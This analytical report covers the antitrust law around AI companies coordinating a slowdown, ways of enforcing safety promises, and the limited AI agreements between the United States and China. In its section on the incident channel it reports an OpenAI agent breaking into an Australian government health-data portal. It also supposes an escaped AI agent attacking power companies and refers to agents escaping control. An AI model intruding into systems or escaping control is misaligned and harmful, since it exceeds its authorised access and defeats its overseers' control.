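Companies can break this law without a written contract. After the financial panic of 1907, Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, began inviting the heads of rival steel companies to dinner in New York, where they told one another what they intended to charge. They signed nothing, and Gary treated their understanding as a matter of honor. Prices held up well through the recession of 1908. When some smaller companies undercut those prices early in 1909, U.S. Steel cut its own.

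The dinners ended in early 1911, some months before the government sued to break up U.S. Steel. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1920 by a vote of 4 to 3. The majority thought the dinners might have been illegal but said their effects had been temporary. It even took the dinners as evidence that U.S. Steel was no monopoly, because a monopoly would not have needed its rivals' help.

Gary's guests were discussing prices and could not cite a public danger as justification. Two later cases about withheld technology are closer to a pause in AI. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Neither case depended on price fixing. In both,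 the companies held back something that would have made their products less harmful, whereas an AI pause would hold back the dangerous product itself. This difference matters morally, but a court might not treat it as legally relevant.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The AI companies' September statements led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (SpaceXAI in the complaint) on behalf of all such subscribers. They say that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

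Plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Endorsing an essay doesn't obviously commit anyone to a particular delay. But in 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had all received the same letter from a theater chain, knew that the others had received it, and then acted alike. Offering to slow down if rivals do the same is also risky, even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a publisher of advertising inserts of inviting its main rival to collude, because of remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors.

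Subscribers can recover damages only if they suffered a loss, so the companies' best defense, though embarrassing, may be that the public record shows very little slowing. The main exception is Anthropic's six-week delay, which the company announced as its own decision.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Courts protect that kind of joint lobbying, even when the law the companies want would reduce competition. Rivals therefore take much less legal risk by lobbying together for a law that slows AI development than by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

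In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation to begin the work". He is right about much of that work, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and any company can delay its own model. But rival companies can't safely agree to a shared limit on pace without an exemption or legislation.

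OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). The talks were probably lawful if they covered only testing methods and incidents, but the plaintiffs' lawyers will want records of any discussion of release dates. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had already warned AI companies in April about improper information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

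### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how a joint pause might operate. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
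3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once a model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
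|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and outside critics | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | Highest, because it could be illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with one auditor | The auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend |
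| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | A regulator | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. They expect separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not experts in that law. Felstead disagrees, because one company's failed test would still force its rivals to stop. He is probably right, since Apple signed separate contracts with five book publishers and federal courts still found that it had organized a conspiracy among them over e-book prices. An independent auditor would still have a better defense than Apple did, because it would not profit from higher prices or delay. Its defense would be stronger if it used objective tests that left it little discretion.

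A pause is most likely to hold if the companies commit themselves, notify one another, allow checks and punish defectors. Felstead observes that these features would also prove that an illegal agreement exists. The overlap is expected, because economists use the same repeated game to explain how cartels survive. A cartel also needs to notice cheating quickly and retaliate, and antitrust law tries to make both difficult.

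The scheme has practical gaps too. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test or as a "similar" model, and they warn that a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause in order to catch up. Participants would also have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed in principle that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but disputes would start over the thresholds for pausing.

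### Who could give permission

On 3 September, state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California proposed a jointly negotiated framework. They argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and said companies should work together until safety had demonstrably overtaken capabilities. Legally, their proposal is closest to an agreement to pause, the riskiest kind.

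Their letter gives the companies no legal protection. A state can shield an anticompetitive agreement only if it adopts a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. Informal federal approval doesn't protect them either. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to support gasoline prices, and the Supreme Court held that this would not have given them immunity. The same rule applies to the regular meetings that companies agreed to hold under the White House Accord.

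A company that wants permission in advance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. Just Security notes that these letters often take months. But in 2020 the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days, so they can move faster.

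General guidance would cover more companies. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually campaigns against regulation, asked them to create a safe harbor for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The old guidelines would not have helped with a pause, because their safe harbor for joint research required at least three other independent research efforts that could serve as close substitutes, and a pause by all the leading developers would leave none.

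The antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance or review letters could help. One recalled that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. These views seem right for sharing test results. But agency guidance cannot stop customers from suing over a real pause, so it would leave the largest legal risk in place.

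Congress could remove the antitrust risk by statute. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses for companies that notify the government. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

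Several members of Congress have proposed exemptions. A bill introduced on 23 July would let companies share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). One trade group that endorsed the bill said it covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives) would go further and protect companies that coordinate to reduce such risks, including by delay.

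The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would save the leading companies a great deal of money. But it is a better argument against a broad exemption than against one that applies only while a public agency supervises the pause.

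Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president the power to permit an agreement to slow down. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate makers of medical supplies. Using it to restrict supply would be new, and an administration that dismisses the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to try.

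American permission would not make such an agreement legal in other countries. In 2004 the European Union stopped approving these agreements in advance, so companies must judge for themselves whether they comply. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver.

### Holding one company to its word

A company does not need permission to make a unilateral promise to slow down, but it is difficult to find someone who can sue if the company breaks it.

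| Route | Who could sue | For what | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | FTC, state attorneys general, sometimes customers | Misleading statements that matter to buyers | Often for privacy promises; no known case on AI safety pledges |
| Securities law | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading statements that matter to investors | Yes, over Boeing's statements about aircraft safety |
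| State frontier AI laws | State attorneys general | Failing to follow a published safety framework | One public accusation against OpenAI; no known lawsuit |
| Private contract | The other party to the contract | Damages or a forfeited sum | Yes, for climate targets; no known case for an AI pause |
| Government purchasing | The government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | Breach of contract or false claims for payment | Yes, for cybersecurity |

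Privacy is the best precedent for deception claims. In the 1990s few American websites were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but a site that published one could face an FTC case for breaking it, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. Enforcement is slow because a first offense usually brings an order rather than a fine.

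To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or went on advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its pledge to pause, which makes it difficult to bring a case over its conduct since then. A case about the earlier years would need evidence that the company already knew it would never pause.

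Some state laws let customers sue companies over false statements. In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a proposed class action filed in June, subscribers say that Anthropic falsely advertised a 50 percent saving on one of its plans. The loss from a false discount is easy to calculate, unlike the loss from a broken promise about catastrophic risk. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued Nike over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, without having to show that they had caused him any loss. Nike settled for $1.5 million. In 2004 California's voters changed the law to require plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

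Securities law has become more relevant since Anthropic listed its shares. Its S-1, the registration statement for the offering, describes its safety thresholds. In an amendment of 10 November, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. If a registration statement contains a materially false claim, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company intended to mislead them. The SEC can also bring charges. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash.

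However, investors can recover only what they lose. If a company secretly broke a promise to slow down and its share price rose, its shareholders would have no loss to claim. Courts also tend to dismiss general statements about a company's values as aspirations that no reasonable investor relies on. Securities law is therefore better suited to deterring false safety reports than to enforcing a promise to slow down.

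California's SB 53 governs conduct more directly because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, although only the attorney general can sue. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity would make a promise hard for a court to enforce.

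Private contracts can be more exact. Alaga and Schuett suggest contractual penalties, with an independent panel to settle disputes, but they point out that a developer could pay the penalty and keep going. A company could also deposit money with a trustee and lose it if an auditor found a breach. Some borrowers already accept similar terms. The Italian utility Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a climate target. It missed one in 2023 and had to pay the higher rate.

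A quarter of a point of interest on $10 billion of debt is $25 million a year, or a little over three hours of Anthropic's sales, so a useful deposit would have to be far larger. If skipping a six-week delay brought in $780 million, as in the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $780 million even if resident evaluators were certain to notice. American courts refuse to enforce penalties far larger than the harm the other party could expect to suffer, and an auditor suffers very little when a training run starts early, so lawyers would have to draft the deposit as a conditional payment rather than a penalty. Each company would have to make its deposit independently, because a joint fund among rivals would bring back the antitrust problem.

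The government can put promises into the contracts under which it buys AI. A supplier that falsely certifies compliance may owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives a share. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket maker, paid $9 million in 2022 after a former employee accused it of misrepresenting its cybersecurity. President Trump has already used purchasing terms to influence AI models, in a July 2025 order that told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to charge suppliers the cost of removing one that doesn't comply. Another administration could require suppliers to host evaluators or observe a waiting period. A company that disliked the terms could give up the contract, and would do so more readily if most of its revenue came from private customers.

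OpenAI faces an unusual constraint because it began as a charity. In October 2025 it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its conversion to a more conventional company. In return, it made commitments to them, including that a safety committee would have the power to halt a model's release. The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI took that power away, but they can't make the committee use it.

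### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

A company can avoid liability under all these routes by not making a promise in the first place. There are already signs of this. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its framework, which made the document much harder to enforce. Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments. Fear of lawsuits may not explain either choice, since both companies also had competitive reasons to keep their options open, and xAI made its change before SB 53 became law.

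Most of these routes also penalize only companies that make promises. The pledge in Han and colleagues' model spread despite its penalties because developers that joined held back only when competing with others that had joined. American law offers no similar benefit to a company that makes a binding promise, but the government could provide one, for instance by favoring such companies when it awards contracts.

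The loss would be smaller than it seems if a company never intended to keep its promise, as Williams and Freund suspected of Anthropic's pledge to pause. But some promises do change behavior. Anthropic built its biological-weapons classifiers to meet a requirement in its own policy that a more cautious lawyer might have removed.

Legislators can reduce the damage by deciding which subjects a company must address, as California did for safety frameworks, and by setting minimum standards, which California did not do. Courts and regulators can also focus on false reports about what companies have already done. A company can decline to promise that it will hold back its next model for 60 days, but if a regulator or a large customer asks how long it held back the last one, it must answer truthfully or openly refuse.

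## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and why not more?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Both had also said people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may train or how fast. The Trump administration believes that the United States is ahead and that rules could end its lead. China asks for cooperation on safety, but it has not offered to slow its own companies and objects to American attempts to slow them through chip controls.

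### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television program, reports that they discussed AI's risks and global governance. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

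In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include these points. The nuclear statement is the two countries' clearest agreement about AI, but it probably required little of them, since there is no sign that either wanted a machine to make that decision. It resembles the superpowers' promise not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, which Downs and colleagues considered easy to keep.

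Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 for his first meeting with Xi that year. They agreed to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On AI, CCTV News reports only that they had a constructive exchange and agreed to hold an official dialogue, which Biden and Xi had already agreed to in 2023. Specialists who assessed the visit in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how much its new channels would achieve.

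The first session took place on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Their teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described the session as the countries' first AI dialogue, but it was the first only under Trump.

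Trump and Xi then held talks at the White House on 24 September. Over the next two days their governments announced three things that bear on AI:

- They would hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session in the autumn.
- They would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- They would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

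The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention that agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

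BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but didn't attribute the phrase to anyone. The Chinese account contains nothing like it, and Bessent didn't use it in his CNBC remarks. Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day. Without better evidence, the phrase is best treated as a journalist's summary rather than a promise by the two governments.

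There is no clear public sign that the dialogue held its November session. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as part of it. But on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or published any results.

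Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They have mostly trade issues left to settle there, including the tariff truce, which expires in January. Neither side has publicly promised a new AI agreement at the meeting.

### Two accounts of each agreement

The governments described the September and November results separately, and their accounts differ.

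| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |
| The dialogue in September | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Its next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Military use, in Shenzhen | People must be involved | No mention |
| AI in general, in Shenzhen | Trump opposes global rules | Xi wants closer coordination on safety |

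ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two September texts together. They are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology, so officials must have negotiated most of the wording. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's text, published the next day, still used "AI". In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, only Trump uses the new term.

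The name matters little, but the disagreement over it is a reason for caution about Bessent's claim of an agreement on military AI. The White House announced an agreement on a word that Beijing then didn't use, so an agreement that only an American official has described may also be looser than it sounds. The Chinese government has not publicly denied the military agreement, and Xi's call for human control is consistent with it. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

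Bessent also described it in more than one way. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would require a person to approve each target, while the second would let a commander approve an operation and leave the choice of targets to software.

Even the stricter version might not prevent a disaster. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September about an American patrol that was preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it carried nuclear material. An officer checked again at the last moment and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People were involved throughout, and a second check prevented the mistake. A useful agreement would therefore need to specify what the person must check and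 how much time they have.

### What a breach would cost

Sorted by the three tests that apply to any such arrangement, the promises look like this:

| Promise | Legal obligation | Could the other side see a breach? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | None | There was no promise to break once both had attended | None |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | None, but both governments published it | Hardly, because command systems are secret | Nothing specified |
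| Official dialogue, May and September 2026 | None | Yes, a session either happens or doesn't | Some embarrassment |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | None | Only if the incident comes to light another way | Loss of trust |
| People in military decisions, November 2026 | None, and only Washington has described it | Hardly | Nothing specified |
| AI under human control, 2026 | None | No, because the phrase is too general | None |

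A missed meeting is the easiest breach to see, and it shows how few consequences a breach has. If the November session didn't take place, neither government seems to have complained.

The incident channel is the most useful item, because both sides have a reason to use it even without penalties. If an escaped Chinese agent broke into American power companies, Beijing would want Washington to know that it was an accident and not an attack. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent that kind of misunderstanding, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI has compared such a channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline let each government explain itself before the other reacted, though it didn't limit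 any weapons.

A government has less reason to report an incident it can hide, because a warning reveals what its models can do and how badly a company controlled them. It also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. The company noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the target had been Chinese, the American government might have had nothing to tell China for most of the summer. A channel between governments needs a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly to their own government, but existing American state laws require that mainly for incidents that have already done serious harm.

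The governments also have not explained when they would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not publicly said who would staff it or what steps would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in the autumn that he understood the channel was already running, but in November Bessent spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

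An open line also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have sometimes withheld military contacts to show displeasure, so these contacts are least reliable in the crises they were created for. An AI channel run by technical staff might be less vulnerable to this than a call between ministers.

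### The argument from the American lead

Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that might restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he opposed it on the grounds that it would harm innovation. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had made a similar argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model. Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and that China obviously would not.

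The argument rests on three claims: whichever country leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, China is close enough to overtake a country that slows down, and China would not slow down too. If all three are true, an American slowdown gives China the advantage and leaves the world no safer. This is hard to dismiss as an argument against the United States slowing down alone.

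The argument that China would not slow down is much weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can check. Nobody has tested whether China would refuse such a limit, because Washington has not publicly offered one. If China refused to slow down while the United States raced, that would not show that it would reject a mutual limit, since either country would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

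Some people in the administration may dislike even a mutual limit because they expect the United States to win a race. In the earlier example of two developers, joint restraint was worth 3 to each side and a race was worth 1. If the United States instead values a race at 4, it prefers racing to joint restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. Inspections wouldn't resolve this, because distrust isn't the problem, and neither would a Chinese threat to resume racing, because the United States already prefers a race. The deadlock ends only if the payoffs change, for example because American leaders come to think that racing is more dangerous or victory less likely.

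Trump's public statements fit deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma, but they are inconsistent. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports that he told Xi in September that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it more. A president who opposes binding rules at home would in any case find it hard to promise them to Beijing. The United States has no federal law that would let it impose an agreed limit on its own companies, and it would need one, or some other legal power, to keep its side of an agreement.

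Bessent argues more narrowly that a technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. Better models help defenders find flaws first. But a lead doesn't let the United States recall an open-weight model that attackers have downloaded, and it doesn't protect against American agents that escape.

### Spending the lead

Dario Amodei accepts much of this reasoning but reaches a different conclusion. In his view, the American lead determines how much democracies can slow down when they have no reliable agreement with China. A country can use some of its lead to make its models safer only if it is well ahead.

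How long the United States could slow down before China caught up depends heavily on the size of its lead. If both countries now advance at the same rate and the United States halves its rate, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a three-month lead would last six. If chip controls also cut China's rate by a quarter, those leads would last 28 and 12 months. They may last longer, because a follower learns from the leader and would slow down somewhat too, as in Gan's model.

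Amodei's version permits some slowing now, without a treaty, but it has two weaknesses. First, the United States can use its lead over China only if American companies slow down together. If Anthropic alone halved its pace, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before a Chinese company did. Second, a longer lead always provides more safety, so there is always a reason to extend it before slowing down. Unless someone decides in advance how large a lead is enough, the argument can justify racing indefinitely.

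### How large the lead is

Estimates differ because they measure different things.

| Measure | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model against the best public closed models, on general benchmarks | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models against the frontier, in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| One of China's largest data centers against the world's largest | November 2026 | About 7 percent of the computing capacity |

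The first figure comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, so China leads the United States in open-weight models. The second figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI.

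Neither directly measures the gap between the countries. Both leave out models that companies have not released to the public, and Anthropic kept Mythos under restricted access for months. A Chinese developer can also use distillation to raise its scores close to the leader's without necessarily becoming able to take the lead. Three months is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of the gap between the two countries' strongest models.

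The gap in hardware looks far larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and puts the ratio of their computing power at about one to 14. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies also have other data centers and rent computing power abroad. Even so, such a large gap between leading sites makes it hard to believe that China could overtake the United States within months.

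The United States and China are close in models but far apart in hardware, which makes agreement harder. If recursive self-improvement speeds up, the country with more chips can run more AI research, and its lead may grow. That gives American officials a reason to wait and negotiate later from a stronger position, and Chinese officials a reason to refuse any cap that would lock in the present ratio of chips. Both might accept a cap that let China catch up in ordinary computing while holding back the most dangerous research, but Washington would have to give up the advantage it values most.

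### What Beijing asks for

Xi's position has changed little between meetings. In September, according to Xinhua, he told Trump that the two countries could compete but should cooperate more, and should develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent misuse of AI. At a dinner in New York in November, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said cooperation should be the main theme of relations and the countries should manage their differences properly, as Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported.

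These statements sound more favorable to restraint than Trump's, but Xi has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training runs, open a laboratory to inspectors or stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Calling for "human control" does not commit a government that already controls its companies closely to anything specific. The phrase about guarding against each other has a clearer target, because it criticizes American export controls. While Washington publicly rejects global rules, Beijing can present itself as the responsible power without conceding much.

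Chinese experts are cautiously positive. After the Beijing summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Less official contacts also continue. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of meetings where American and Chinese experts from universities and think tanks discuss the dangers they share.

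Others are more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Chinese officials who believe Washington fears losing will tend to see an American proposal for limits as an attempt to stop China just as it catches up. American officials who think China is behind are similarly suspicious of Chinese proposals.

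Writing in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the most practical suggestion, which is that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He calls the September agreement a good first step but notes that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. There is some common ground here, since Bessent has said he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

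Abiri argues that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way of a rule requiring tests for dangerous abilities. At first, such a rule would fall more heavily on the United States, because China already requires a security assessment before many public launches and American federal law requires nothing similar. But a serious test would burden China too, because it would apply to the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish and that Beijing uses to build goodwill abroad.

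### Slowing China without its consent

The United States already restrains Chinese AI development without an agreement. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are enforceable against the companies that sell chips, which face fines and criminal charges if they violate them. China never agreed to the controls, so it isn't breaking a promise when a Chinese company obtains the chips anyway.

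On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Earlier rules mostly governed where a chip went, not who used it, so a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without importing any. Caixin reported on 24 November that Washington had also blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, and that one of the companies had links to Alibaba.

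The best chip China can still buy is Nvidia's H200, and only under license. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

The evidence on how well the controls work is mixed:

- The small size of Huawei's site compared with Colossus 2 suggests that they have limited the quantity of computing power in China.
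- The three-month gap in public models suggests that they have limited the quality of Chinese models much less.
- Smuggling continues. The Center for a New American Security estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with his company's chips, according to PBS News.
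- Chinese substitutes are improving. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's latest chips handle a substantial share of live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training.

Nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be without the controls. They might have been level with American ones by now, in which case the controls have given the United States a lead of a few months. It is too early to judge the restriction on rented computing power, which could matter more than the earlier rules if Chinese companies did much of their training abroad.

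Export controls could help an agreement by lengthening the lead that Amodei wants to use and by giving Washington something to trade. Beijing wants better chips, and Washington could allow their sale in return for a limit on training. Without such a trade, it is hard to see what the United States would offer, since it is unlikely to slow its own companies in exchange for Chinese promises alone.

The restrictions could also make an agreement harder to reach. Many Chinese commentators think more restrictions will push their companies to become self-sufficient, and the small number of H200 orders is consistent with that. Each chip that China makes for itself reduces what Washington can offer later. Measures announced in the week of a summit also strengthen the argument of those in Beijing who think American talk of safety is a cover for containment.

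A larger problem is that the controls don't depend on how China behaves on AI safety. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, reversed itself that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and approved the stronger H200 in December. Beijing has reason to conclude that access to chips depends on trade, money and American domestic politics.

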